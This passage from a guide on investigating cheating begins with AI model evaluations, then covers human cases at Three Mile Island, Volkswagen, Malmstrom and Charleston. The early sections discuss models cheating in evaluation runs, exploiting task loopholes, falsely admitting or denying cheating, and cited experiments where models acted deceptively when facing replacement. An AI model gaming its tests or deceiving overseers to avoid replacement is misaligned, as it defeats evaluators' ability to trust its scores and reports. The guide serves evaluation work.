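Models can give in to a suggestion even when the evaluator offers no deal and applies little pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study of ten models that changed 46 percent of their answers on classification tasks when asked "are you sure?" Some of those changes may have been corrections. In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by the guide *For chatting with ai*, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged its correct answer. These are older models, and newer ones may be much less suggestible. An evaluator can test how suggestible a model is by asking the same accusing question about runs in which it didn't cheat.

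A promise of leniency can reassure a teacher who fears losing a job or licence, but a model has neither to lose. Threats and promises can still affect a model's answers because they are part of the text it responds to. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models took deceptive or harmful actions when they faced replacement. The closest thing to an amnesty is OpenAI's training method, which rewards admissions. It requires many rounds of training before the interview, so an investigator cannot offer it on the spot.

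### Acting on the answers

Suppose a model cheats in 120 of 1,000 runs. When asked after each run whether it cheated, it answers yes for half of the runs in which it cheated and 5 percent of those in which it didn't. These rates are invented, but the cheating rate is similar to those AISI found.

| | Cheating runs | Honest runs | Share that involved cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model admits cheating | 60 | 44 | about 58% |
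| Model denies cheating | 60 | 836 | about 7% |

An evaluator who read only the 104 transcripts with admissions could find half the cheating with about a tenth of the work. An admission is therefore a good lead, especially if it includes the command or file involved. The evaluator still has to check it, because more than two in five admissions in this example are false.

A denial lowers the chance that a run involved cheating from 12 percent to about 7 percent, which isn't enough to accept the score without other checks. An evaluator who gets no admissions should first ask the model the same questions about runs where people have already confirmed cheating.

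## Deciding whether cheating is isolated or systemic

Once an investigator has confirmed that a technician or an AI model cheated, they need to find out how widespread the cheating is and whether it is likely to happen again. Isolated cheating is limited to identified people, tasks or occasions, which share nothing with others that is likely to cause more of it. Systemic cheating arises from conditions across a unit, an organisation or a test, so other people or models will probably cheat even after the first ones are gone.

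Investigators can't tell whether cheating is isolated or systemic just by counting the people involved. If six friends bribe a clerk at a printing firm for one set of exam papers, and the firm dismisses the clerk, the case may be isolated. The power company's open folder is a wider problem even if only one technician ever used it.

### Signs of a wider problem

It is hard to blame one small group for cheating that occurs in several offices or over several years, as it did in Atlanta's schools. But how widespread cheating appears depends on where investigators have looked. At Malmstrom, the number of missile officers under suspicion grew as the inquiry continued. An organisation that has found cheating in the only office it checked doesn't yet know whether it also happened in the others.

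The method of cheating can show how cases are connected. If two offices hold the same answer file, with the same typing error, somebody passed it from one to the other, and the investigator can try to trace the route. If the two offices cheated in different ways and had no contact, closing one route will not affect the other. This is often more worrying, because it suggests that people in both places had a similar reason to cheat.

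What supervisors knew about the cheating, and how they responded, is important evidence of whether it is systemic. Staff who see a supervisor ignore cheating, or join in, will reasonably conclude that the organisation accepts it. If a supervisor reported the cheating the same day they discovered it, that is evidence that the organisation does not accept it.

The investigator can test how easy the cheating is by trying to repeat it. If a new employee with an ordinary login can find the answers in five minutes, the weakness is systemic, whether or not anybody else has used it.

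Earlier warnings are easy to miss because organisations usually file each one as a separate incident. Three "one-off" cases in five years are worth re-examining together. But an organisation that records every complaint will have more warnings on file than one that records none, so more warnings do not always mean a worse problem.

### How much the checks could have missed

Suppose the power company picks 60 exam papers at random from all its sites, examines them thoroughly and finds no cheating. If a share p of all its papers involved cheating, the chance that 60 random papers would all be clean is

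(1 − p)⁶⁰

The chance that all 60 checks come back clean falls to 5 percent when p, the rate of cheating, is about 4.9 percent. Any higher rate would probably have shown up, so 4.9 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. For n clean checks, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty clean checks are therefore compatible with cheating on about one paper in twenty, or about 100 papers if the company held 2,000. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 clean checks.

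The true rate may well be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that is plausible given the checks. The bound is also correct only if a check always detects cheating. If a check detects only half of it, the bound doubles to nearly 10 percent. The papers also have to be selected at random, because the company can learn little about other exam rooms from sixty clean papers from the best-supervised one.

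When an investigator has found cheats by two separate routes, the overlap between the lists helps to estimate how many people both routes missed. Suppose interviews name 40 people and message records flag 30, with 20 people on both lists. The interviews found 20 of the 30 people in the records, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the cheats, then 40 is two-thirds of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

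The two lists contain 50 different people, so about ten remain unknown. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next. With lists this short, chance alone makes a true total anywhere from about 50 to 70 plausible.

The estimate will be too low if the two sources are linked, as they usually are in an investigation. Interviewers who have read the messages will ask about the people in them, so those people are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose 100 people cheated. Independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about 12 names, and the formula would give 100. If the interviewers' questions raise the overlap to 20, the formula gives 60. The estimate will also be too low if some people are hard to find through either source, such as a manager who never writes anything down and whom nobody dares to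 name.

Other faults make the estimate too high. If ten of the 40 people named in interviews are innocent and appear on no other list, the correct calculation is 30 × 30 / 20, which gives only 45. Sources that cover different offices will also barely overlap, which greatly inflates the estimated number of unknown cheats.

### Separating the model from the task

An evaluator of AI systems can run many models repeatedly on the same tasks and compare the results. The grid below uses invented numbers to show how many runs out of 20 had confirmed cheating.

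| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total without Task 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 60 |
| Model B | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 60 |
| Model C | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 60 |
| Model D | 6 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 18 of 60 |

All four models cheat often on Task 2, so the evaluator should suspect the task first. Perhaps somebody left the answer in a folder that the models can read. CAISI's results on CVE-Bench, where models from two developers found the same loopholes, fit this pattern. Model D also cheats on all the other tasks, where the other three models rarely cheat, so the evaluator should look for a cause in Model D as well.

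If an evaluator published only one figure per model, they would report that Model A cheats in 12.5 percent of runs, even though nine of its ten cases come from one faulty task, Task 2. The evaluator could test this explanation by repairing Task 2 and rerunning it. If the explanation is right, Models A, B and C should almost stop cheating. The evaluator should also run Model D with the same instructions and harness as the others, in case a difference there caused its results. If only one model had cheated on one task, the evaluator would have to read the transcripts to tell whether the task or the model was the cause.

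The same grid works with people as rows and exams as columns. At Three Mile Island, one man cheated repeatedly, and several people cheated on unsupervised tests.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered that the undamaged reactor, Unit 1, stay shut until a hearing had decided whether the company, Metropolitan Edison, could run it safely. Unit 1's operators also had to earn their licences again.

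Two shift supervisors who took the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) licensing exams in April 1981 gave identical or nearly identical answers to most of the questions, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982), a ruling by the three judges who conducted the hearing. The Board used letters for most employees to protect their privacy, and called these two men O and W. A shift supervisor is in charge of the reactor, and at night may have to direct the first response to an emergency. A consultant who worked on one set of papers noticed the similarities. The head of the NRC's licensing branch marked another set by the same two men and did not notice any, partly, he said, because he had 17 papers to mark.

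O and W could copy because the NRC's supervision was weak. The examiner was supposed to proctor the exam, but he also had to review the questions and answer key with company staff while the candidates were writing. That left the candidates unsupervised for long periods. A former NRC examiner testified that the agency's staff saw a proctor's main job as answering questions about the exam. The arrangements were apparently typical except for the unusually large number of candidates, so other plants probably had the same weakness, even if few people had exploited it.

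In July 1981, before the NRC knew how many people had cheated, its chairman, Palladino, ordered a review of how the agency ran its exams, including proctoring and the spacing of candidates (*Operator Licensing Examinations*, 1981). He told staff to act before the investigation ended if that seemed necessary.

#### The first inquiries

The NRC carried out four investigations. Its Office of Inspector and Auditor began the first, but within days the chairman transferred the work to the Office of Inspection and Enforcement, which also conducted the other three. The Aamodts, a family who opposed the company in the hearing, complained that the enforcement office's first investigation was far too narrow. The auditors had already concluded from the exam papers that O and W had cheated. Aamodt (1982), in *Supplement to Aamodt Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, objected that the enforcement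 office then put most of its effort into getting the two men to confess.

The office interviewed only 11 of the other 34 candidates, chosen because they had sat near O and W. It asked them broad questions from a prepared list. Managers from the company sat in on nearly all the interviews, although the investigators had asked that they stay out. The Aamodts were arguing a case, but most of these details come from the investigators' own reports and testimony.

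Those interviews could establish little, as the calculation for clean checks shows. Even if the office had chosen the 11 people at random and every interview had been certain to expose a cheat, there could still have been six more cheats among the 34, since a random group of 11 would miss all six about 7.5 percent of the time. In reality, a cheat could deny it in front of a manager, so the interviews ruled out even less.

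The Licensing Board was kinder to the investigators. It thought their work was thorough and adequate overall, and that managers had a legitimate reason for wanting to attend the interviews. But it criticised the investigators for not following up a report from Henry Shipman, the plant's operating engineer. Shipman had volunteered that someone approached him at a coffee machine during an exam and asked a question, which he answered without thinking. He said he could not remember who it was. Only eight candidates could have asked him. Five of them had already made general denials of cheating, but the investigators did not go back to ask any of the eight about the coffee machine. The Board rejected their excuse that they lacked time, since they had only one question to ask eight people.

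#### The reopened hearing

The company also had consultants from Pennsylvania State University compare answers on its own training tests. They found further suspicious similarities, and the company told the Board. In autumn 1981 the Board reopened the hearing and appointed a law professor, Gary Milhollin, as Special Master to hear the evidence and write a report, which the Board could accept or reject.

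Milhollin found two more cheats, control room operators known as G and H, who had given nearly identical answers on the company's weekly quizzes. He cleared another pair, S and Y, because their matching answers followed the training materials almost word for word. Some quizzes had no proctor, operators took others home, and crews answered some together. The company admitted it had never made clear that cooperation was forbidden.

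The Board agreed with Milhollin about most of the cheating on paper, but disagreed about the penalties and about the people higher up.

| Who | Special Master | Licensing Board |
|---|---|---|
| O and W, shift supervisors | Cheated; prosecutors should consider charges | Cheated; no recommendation on prosecution |
| G and H, control room operators | Cheated; should not operate Unit 1 | Cheated; should accept two weeks' suspension without pay |
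| Shipman, operating engineer | Lied about not remembering; should not work on Unit 1 until he names the person or explains credibly why he can't | Probably lied; the company's reprimand was enough |
| Husted, instructor | Asked another candidate for an answer | Not proved |
| Ross, operations manager | Kept the proctor away and loosened the marking in bad faith | Unfounded |
| The operations staff as a whole | Integrity inadequate | Performed well under stress |

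The finding about Michael Ross, the manager of operations, mattered most for deciding whether the cheating was systemic. If he had arranged for his staff to cheat on a government exam, nobody could have treated the matter as the misconduct of a few operators. The main witness, a former employee, remembered Ross saying that he had got the NRC to expand the answer key and had kept the proctor out of the room for a very long time. The witness took this as an admission, but he also told investigators that Ross might have been bragging. Three other employees remembered similar remarks as an attempt to cheer up the crew.

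Milhollin examined 12 questions where the company's reviewers had asked for changes to the answer key, and objected to the requests on two of them. The Licensing Board thought one of these requests was arguably right and the other was wrong but not dishonest. Milhollin had watched Ross testify, while the Board had only the transcript. Even so, the Board's conclusion seems better, because the accusation depended on one man's interpretation of an ambiguous remark. Whatever Ross intended, though, the NRC was asking him to help decide which answers it would accept on an exam he had just taken.

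#### How sure the Board could be about the total

The Board named O, W, G and H as definite cheats. It also found that a foreman had probably let W copy from him, and accepted that it had not identified the person who asked Shipman for an answer. It thought the hearing had probably exposed almost all the cheating that mattered, but said it could not be certain without an independent source for the total.

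It gave two reasons for its confidence. The company, its opponents, the state of Pennsylvania and the NRC's staff had all searched the papers for matching answers. The operators had also testified separately about rumours of cheating, and after a while the same rumours kept coming up.

Repetition of this kind, like a large overlap between two lists, would suggest that few names are missing if the sources were independent, but rumours are far from independent. Ten people may repeat a story that started with one of them, as the Board pointed out when it considered the rumours about another foreman. The operators may also have repeated only the stories already circulating.

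The Aamodts objected that a search for matching answers would miss candidates who had shared ideas without copying each other's words. The Board dismissed this as a "philosophical argument" and said that an opportunity to cheat doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Both points are sound. The search must rarely have detected careful cheating, so the four names are a minimum, but nothing in the record shows how many more people cheated. The candidates retook the NRC exam in October 1981 under much stricter supervision. The results were good evidence of whether they knew their jobs, but could not show who had cheated in April.

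#### What the denials were worth

The similarities at first made the company's lawyer, John Wilson, suspicious, but G and H convinced him that they had studied together and memorised the same material. The Licensing Board called him naive. It criticised his informal interviews and his failure to ask a technical expert whether their explanations made sense.

The Board instead checked whether the men, who denied cheating, could explain the similarities in their papers. In one quiz, both had listed ten sets of valves and other equipment in the same order, which appeared in no training document. G said that they had ranked the items by importance while studying together, then memorised the list. This was a good explanation, and expert witnesses confirmed that all but one item was in order of importance. But H, who had not heard G's testimony, first said he couldn't remember why he had used that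 order, then suggested that it followed the plant's systems. If they had worked out the ranking together, he should have been able to say so.

The Board was cautious about statements it couldn't check. An NRC investigator had pretended to know that Husted, the instructor, had asked another candidate for an answer during the exam. According to the investigator, the candidate was startled and admitted it. The candidate denied saying so, and neither of the two investigators present had taken notes, so the Board gave the supposed admission no weight.

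It suspected that Shipman remembered who had spoken to him, but he had reported the incident himself, and nobody would have known about it otherwise. Punishing him heavily for an incomplete report would have taught other employees not to report incidents at all.

#### The take-home test of 1979

The company had received a clear warning two years before the licensing exams. The supervisor of operations at Unit 2, known as VV, had scored below 80 percent on four sections of an annual exam operators had to take to keep their licences. He didn't attend the remedial classes, so the training department gave him take-home tests. By the evening of July 1, 1979, he had reached his final deadline and was due to leave for a holiday the next day. He got a subordinate, known as O, to do part of the work and handed it in, still in O's handwriting. O went on to cheat on the NRC's exam less than two years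 later.

The training department noticed the handwriting but gave VV credit for the work, including a mark of 89.1 percent on one section. Gary Miller, the station manager, questioned both men. O said he hadn't known he was helping with an exam, and Miller let him off with a warning. In August, Miller certified to the NRC that VV had completed the programme, quoting the 89.1 percent mark. Miller later said VV had taken an oral test on that section, but the company never produced a record of one. The Licensing Board concluded that the certification was a false statement and called for an investigation. It also agreed with Milhollin that the company had ample evidence that O should not have been allowed to take the 1981 exam.

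The company's president mentioned the 1979 incident to the NRC during the 1981 inquiry. The agency's investigators did not think it was relevant to their case, and the staff held that nobody had broken a reporting rule. In *Operator Cheating at TMI-1*, a memo to his fellow NRC commissioners, Gilinsky (1981) wrote that he was surprised the staff had treated the matter so casually. He wanted the rules changed if they did not already require companies to report such cases.

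The 1979 episode was among the most important facts in the case for judging how far the cheating went. The same man had cheated on an unsupervised test at another reactor, for the benefit of a senior supervisor, and managers who knew took little action against him. The Board said the episode had no direct relevance to the reopened hearing because it involved Unit 2 and happened before the period in question, which may have been right as a matter of procedure.

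#### Sanctions and new rules

O and W resigned. The company reprimanded Shipman and had already moved VV to a job without supervisory duties. The Licensing Board imposed a $100,000 penalty on the company for negligence in protecting its exams, and recommended that the Commission impose it if the Board lacked the authority. The Board allowed Unit 1 to restart, provided that independent auditors checked the training and testing programme for two years and that the company routinely searched exam answers for signs of cheating. Three groups, including the Aamodts, appealed the restart decision to the NRC Appeal Board.

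The NRC replaced its vague guidance on proctoring with explicit requirements. It also told reviewers to check at least one question in half of an exam's categories, for half of the applicants. The Board said it did not know the basis for these numbers, and its doubts were reasonable, because a random half of the applicants will include both members of a copying pair only about a quarter of the time. A reviewer could easily read only one of two identical papers and see nothing wrong.

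In April 1983, the NRC wrote to companies with reactors that they could no longer rely on unproctored, take-home or on-shift tests to certify operators (*Integrity of the Requalification Examinations*, 1983). The letter described a case like VV's without naming the plant. The NRC also warned that it would refuse to issue or renew a licence because of cheating on such tests.

The NRC's *Recent Felony Conviction for Cheating on Reactor Operator Requalification Tests* (1985) reports that a federal court found VV, the former Unit 2 supervisor, guilty of two felonies in November 1984. He received two years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $2,000 fine. The NRC had also fined the company $100,000, on the principle that companies are responsible for their employees' actions, and $40,000 for other people's cheating on company quizzes and mock exams.

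The cheating at Three Mile Island was partly isolated and partly systemic. The investigators could prove cheating by only a few people, and the Board found no evidence that managers had encouraged it. But the weak supervision affected every candidate, and the 1979 case showed that dismissing O and W would not have fixed it.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed their official laboratory tests in the United States, and the case began when researchers tested them in different conditions. In 2013, a West Virginia University team working for a non-profit group fitted portable equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW, all diesels, and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

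Regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency asked for an explanation. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a software update, but the emissions remained too high. In September 2015, it admitted to the regulators that its cars contained software that recognised the test.

The following month, the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. This was already hard to believe, because the software had appeared in several models over about seven years, and many people must have worked on the engines and approved them. One employee might hide a change in one product, but would normally need help to keep it in place through new models and questions from officials.

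Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It admitted that supervisors knew about the software and told engineers to keep using it, and that employees destroyed documents as the investigation approached. The plea established that the cheating was organised and involved several levels of the company, but not how much the most senior executives knew.

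### The cost of each mistake

An organisation that treats systemic cheating as the work of a few bad people will punish them and change nothing else. The next group then faces the same unsupervised exam or the same instruction from a boss to cheat. Organisations are tempted to make this mistake because it takes little effort and lets managers avoid blame, which often falls on junior staff instead. Metropolitan Edison made a similar mistake in 1979, when it dealt with O and VV individually and did not ask whether a take-home test could show that anyone was fit to run a reactor.

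An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and blame everybody for what a few people did. The honest operators at Unit 1 had passed the April exam and then had to take it again. They were probably ridiculed locally, and the Licensing Board thought they had good reason to be bitter. It also worried that the proceedings were distracting them from their work in the control room. Collective blame can also make future cheating harder to detect, because people are less likely to report a colleague if the whole crew will suffer.

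An organisation can fairly require everyone to retake an exam if it can no longer trust any of the scores, but it should state that reason plainly. Even if six of the other 34 candidates cheated in April 1981, the remaining 28 did nothing wrong.

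## Root causes in organisations

In a root-cause review, investigators look for the conditions that made the cheating likely, whereas in a disciplinary inquiry they decide whether a named person broke a rule and what penalty that person deserves. So a root-cause review depends on frank accounts from many people, including honest ones who saw what was going on.

Organisations often separate the review of root causes from the disciplinary investigation because people say less when an answer could get them punished. An officer can hardly explain why colleagues share test answers without admitting to having known about it. But reviewers who never look at the misconduct may recommend changes that are unrelated to it.

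The US Air Force used both arrangements in 2014, after missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to their monthly tests. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the country's nuclear missile and bomber forces, ordered a single investigation to judge the accused and examine testing and leadership. He also set up a separate Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen interviewed their peers about working conditions. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that the improvement programme did not examine the misconduct or try to explain it. The investigating team did try to explain it, but Burns (2014) reports in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the team could not interview the four officers at the centre of the sharing, who had hired lawyers at the outset.

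### Counting the officers at Malmstrom

The Air Force discovered the cheating by chance. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* describes a drug inquiry into two officers at a California base. Their phones held messages to or from 11 officers at other bases, including two at Malmstrom. When investigators searched Malmstrom officers' phones, they found test material.

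The published totals differ because the inquiry kept growing and officials counted different groups. The table combines figures from Lowther, Burns and two Pentagon briefings: the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (January 2014) and the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (March 2014).

| Total | Who it includes |
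|---:|---|
| 34 | One sender, 16 recipients and 17 officers who came forward, mid-January |
| 92 | Everyone suspected of cheating or of knowing about it, late January |
| 98 | 88 cases the investigating team reviewed, plus 10 that criminal investigators kept |
| 79 | Officers against whom the team substantiated the allegations, out of the 88 |
| 100 | 82 facing discipline, 9 cleared and 9 still with criminal investigators, late March |

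Some reports give a total of 91, which can mean the officers still implicated after nine of the 100 were cleared. It can also mean the officers whose cases were being handled by their commanders, since criminal investigators had the other nine. This second group includes the officers who were cleared.

Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 officers by what they did. Of these, 28 both sent and received answers, 30 only received them, nine asked for and received them, and four only sent them. Three asked but received nothing, and five knew about the cheating and kept quiet. In total, 67 officers received answers and 32 sent them.

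### Looking for the cause

#### The timeline

A timeline helps reviewers rule out causes that came too late. The Air Force first believed that the sharing took place in August and September 2013, but messages on the phones showed possible cheating as early as November 2011. Malmstrom's failed nuclear safety and security inspection in August 2013 could have made commanders more anxious about test scores, but it can't have started the cheating, because it happened almost two years after the first known messages.

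Inspections tightened after 2007, early enough that they could have contributed to the cheating. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) describes how airmen that year mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which then flew across the country. The cheating may also have begun well before 2011, since phones hold only the messages their owners kept. One officer told investigators it had gone on "for years". Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, pointed out that three-quarters of the accused at Malmstrom were lieutenants, who had probably picked up the habit from people already there.

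#### Was it ignorance?

The most obvious reason to cheat on a test is not knowing the answers. The Air Force could check whether its missile officers knew them because the head of US Strategic Command had ordered the whole missile force to retake the exam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers retook it and 95.6 percent passed, a rate the Pentagon's press secretary called in line with past averages.

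The 34 officers already under suspicion did not take part, so the result doesn't directly measure what they knew. But the Air Force soon suspected another 58. Even if all 58 sat the retest and accounted for all 21 failures, which is unlikely, 37 of them passed. Officials and Lowther say nobody cheated in order to pass. An officer caught cheating has good reason to claim this, but the retest makes it believable for most of them.

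The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders wanted 100. The average score on the retest was 95. Officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. An officer with a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would have about a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of a perfect test and about a 40 percent chance (0.99⁹⁰) of three perfect tests in a month. Such an officer would almost never fail a test, but in most months would score below 100 on at least one.

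#### Comparing the other bases

The two other missile bases used the same kind of tests and the same pass mark as Malmstrom. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James visited all three in January 2014 and heard the same complaints about fear and the need to be perfect. Investigators found no cheating at the other two. If they were right, pressure for perfect scores cannot fully explain the cheating at Malmstrom.

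The comparison is weaker than it looks because the investigators searched harder at Malmstrom. They had the contents of officers' phones there, while at the other bases they held focus groups and Wilson had every crew member asked about leaked tests. Reporters at the March briefing found it hard to believe that a cultural problem had produced cheating at only one base. Wilson replied that his investigators had followed the evidence and it hadn't led to other bases. But the investigators had found evidence that instructors at Vandenberg, the California base that trained new officers for all three missile bases, had "conditioned" them to "expect help on tests". It would be surprising if only the officers sent to Malmstrom had received such help.

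#### The barriers that failed

Reviewers can also list every safeguard that should have stopped the cheating and ask why each one failed. One at Malmstrom was the duty to report a colleague. Dozens of officers knew about the sharing, and James said that one person speaking up could have made it "very different". Another was the protection of classified material, which failed when somebody texted a photograph of a classified answer. The testing schedule may have been a third, since a leaked answer helps only someone who hasn't finished the same test.

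Supervision also failed, although it is unclear how much the supervisors knew. The investigators concluded that no commander took part in the cheating or knew its specific forms. In their survey of missile officers, however, 60.2 percent agreed at least to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour, and 10.4 percent declined to answer. Both findings could be true if leaders knew that officers "helped" each other but never saw the text messages. The survey measured what officers believed about their leaders, and some officers had a motive to spread the blame.

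#### Asking why, repeatedly

Another common method is to ask why the problem happened, then why that answer is true, and so on. For Malmstrom, the chain might look like this:

1. Officers shared answers because they wanted 100 percent instead of 90.
2. They wanted 100 because commanders used the scores, sometimes alone, to decide whom to promote.
3. Commanders relied on scores because the missile force treated any error as unacceptable and tried to eliminate errors by testing and inspection.
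4. Inspections grew stricter after the mishaps of 2007 and 2008, while staffing remained too low.
5. Staffing was low because the Air Force had given other missions priority since the end of the Cold War.

The evidence is weaker for links further down the list. Officers described the second and third links directly to James and the investigators. The last two depend more on Lowther's interpretation of the force's history and on what current and former officers told him.

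A single chain also leaves out other causes. This one explains why officers wanted perfect scores, but not why so many thought sharing answers was acceptable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014) attributes this to leaders who, according to investigators, pressed for top marks while "tacitly condoning" rule-bending that helped officers who would probably have missed a perfect score. A young officer who hears both messages can easily conclude that commanders care about the score and not about how anyone gets it.

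#### Would removing the condition have prevented it?

Wilson thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians". But 32 officers were found to have sent answers, so at least 28 besides those four did, though some may only have forwarded what the four supplied. Removing the four might have shut down this ring, but another officer could have started one as long as everybody still needed perfect scores.

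The use of scores in promotion is a more likely root cause. Most of these officers could pass without help, so they would have had much less reason to cheat if only passing had counted. The apparent absence of cheating at the other bases suggests that this motive wasn't enough by itself, and that a ring of this size also needed people willing to supply the answers.

Post-Cold War neglect is the hardest cause to test. It affected the whole missile force for two decades, so nobody can say how much cheating better funding would have prevented.

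### What the Air Force changed

Almost immediately after the investigation, the Air Force made the monthly tests pass/fail and, according to GBH's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014), stopped recording individual scores. It later replaced the tests with an extra session in a launch-centre simulator, where officers could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes Take Root in Missile Community* reports that crews would also get a standard bank of up to 500 things they had to know. Publishing what officers must know makes a leaked question much less useful.

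These changes fit the diagnosis well because they remove the scores commanders could use to rank officers. One drawback is that analysts also lose the scores they might have screened for signs of cheating.

A year later, Lowther revisited the bases and wrote that the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the improvement programme's recommendations, a figure that combines finished reforms with ones that had barely started. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cultural Change, 85 Feet Underground*, a squadron commander at another base says that his squadron's morale and performance improved once the pressure for perfect scores eased, though he isn't an independent judge of his own unit.

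Outside auditors found slower progress on the wider reforms. Two 2014 Pentagon reviews of the nuclear forces had produced 247 detailed recommendations. More than four years later, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that 91 were still open and that the Pentagon's tools for tracking them were out of date and incomplete. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* later identified problems with using the military's own surveys to assess morale. Many of the open recommendations had nothing to do with tests, so the delay doesn't mean that the testing reforms failed. Better morale and completed paperwork also don't show that officers stopped cheating.

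### The Navy's inquiry at Charleston

News of the Malmstrom case helped expose another cheating ring. On February 2, 2014, a sailor at the Navy's nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, told his superiors that instructors were cheating on a qualification exam. The unit trains people to run the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the sailor had read about Malmstrom and become more worried about getting caught.

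The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 people were involved in the cheating, but investigators eventually implicated 78. The Navy expelled 34 of them, suspended the punishment of two and exonerated 32, while ten remained under criminal investigation. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports more than 950 interviews of over 800 people. Admiral John Richardson, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had expected to find cheating elsewhere but concluded that it was confined to one unit.

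The barriers to cheating at Charleston had failed badly. Before 2007, somebody had taken a file with all 600 answers to the unit's five exams. The unit gave the exams in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although written rules required frequent changes. A candidate with the file needed only a tip about which exam was next.

The investigators concluded that the Navy needed "measures to discourage the motivation to cheat" as well as tighter exam security. When Richardson met the accused individually, they commonly said that they had seen little risk of getting caught and that the work was stressful. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), sailors needed this qualification to become chief petty officers, and some had bought homes in Charleston in the hope of getting it. They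 routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied.

The independent reviewers still thought the Navy's inquiry was too narrow, because investigators had established what the accused did without examining whether the wider organisation and its leaders had contributed. They considered the Malmstrom investigation more useful because it covered both. The Navy left the wider question to Richardson, so he was examining the culture of a programme he ran himself.

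In another Navy case, a review limited to the unit where the cheating was discovered would have missed its cause. Navy Times' *RDCs pushed recruits to cheat on boot camp PT* (2015) describes two junior sailors caught falsifying fitness scores on their first day at a nuclear school in Charleston. They said they had learned to do it at boot camp, where an instructor had made clear that their partners should never fail.

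### Objections to root-cause reviews

#### Stopping at a convenient cause

A reviewer can always ask "why" once more, so where to stop depends partly on judgement and on whom the answer would embarrass. The investigators at Malmstrom emphasised contradictory leadership. In a statement about the nuclear forces as a whole, the U.S. Department of Defense named a lack of sustained focus, attention and resources as the root cause. Fujii-Takamoto blamed nearly 25 years of neglect and argued that the Air Force had missed this history because it relied on a model of human error. The Malmstrom investigators found fault with leaders far up the chain of command, but the Air Force punished nobody above the base's commanders.

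Hospitals use root-cause analysis after serious mistakes, and research on them supports the worry about convenient answers. In a 2017 paper, Kellogg and colleagues studied 302 such analyses from one American academic hospital. The most common recommendation was more training, and the same types of accident kept recurring.

One remedy is to judge a review by the changes it recommends. Patient-safety specialists at the US Department of Veterans Affairs rank a fix as stronger if it depends less on people remembering to behave well. They rate reminders and training as weak, and redesigning equipment to make the mistake impossible as strong. By the same standard, the Air Force's campaign to reinforce "core values" after Malmstrom was weak, and abolishing the scores was strong. A reviewer can reasonably stop at a cause that someone can remove, provided that removing it would make a large difference.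 For example, a reviewer could stop at how officers earn promotion, which a base commander can change, without tracing the problem back to the end of the Cold War.

#### Hindsight

Warning signs look obvious once people know that something went wrong. PBS reported that a 2013 review had rated the Malmstrom missile force "thoroughly professional", while officers were already sharing test answers. Only after the scandal did the tests seem to invite cheating.

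In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent. Reviewers of a cheating case may similarly judge ordinary exam arrangements more harshly because they know someone exploited them.

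Documents written before the cheating was discovered are the best protection against hindsight bias. A 2013 study by the research organisation RAND had already highlighted low morale among missile crews, so that explanation wasn't invented afterwards. Reviewers can also apply the same checklist to units where nobody cheated. If unlocked cabinets and anxious officers are just as common there, neither is likely to explain why only some units cheated.

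#### Pressure that most people resist

Critics reasonably ask how pressure can be the cause of cheating when most people under pressure don't cheat. At Malmstrom, investigators substantiated the allegations against 79 of roughly 200 missile officers. At Charleston, where about 300 sailors served as instructors, 78 people were implicated, and 46 of them were either punished or still under criminal investigation. Many colleagues at both sites faced the same demands and apparently stayed honest.

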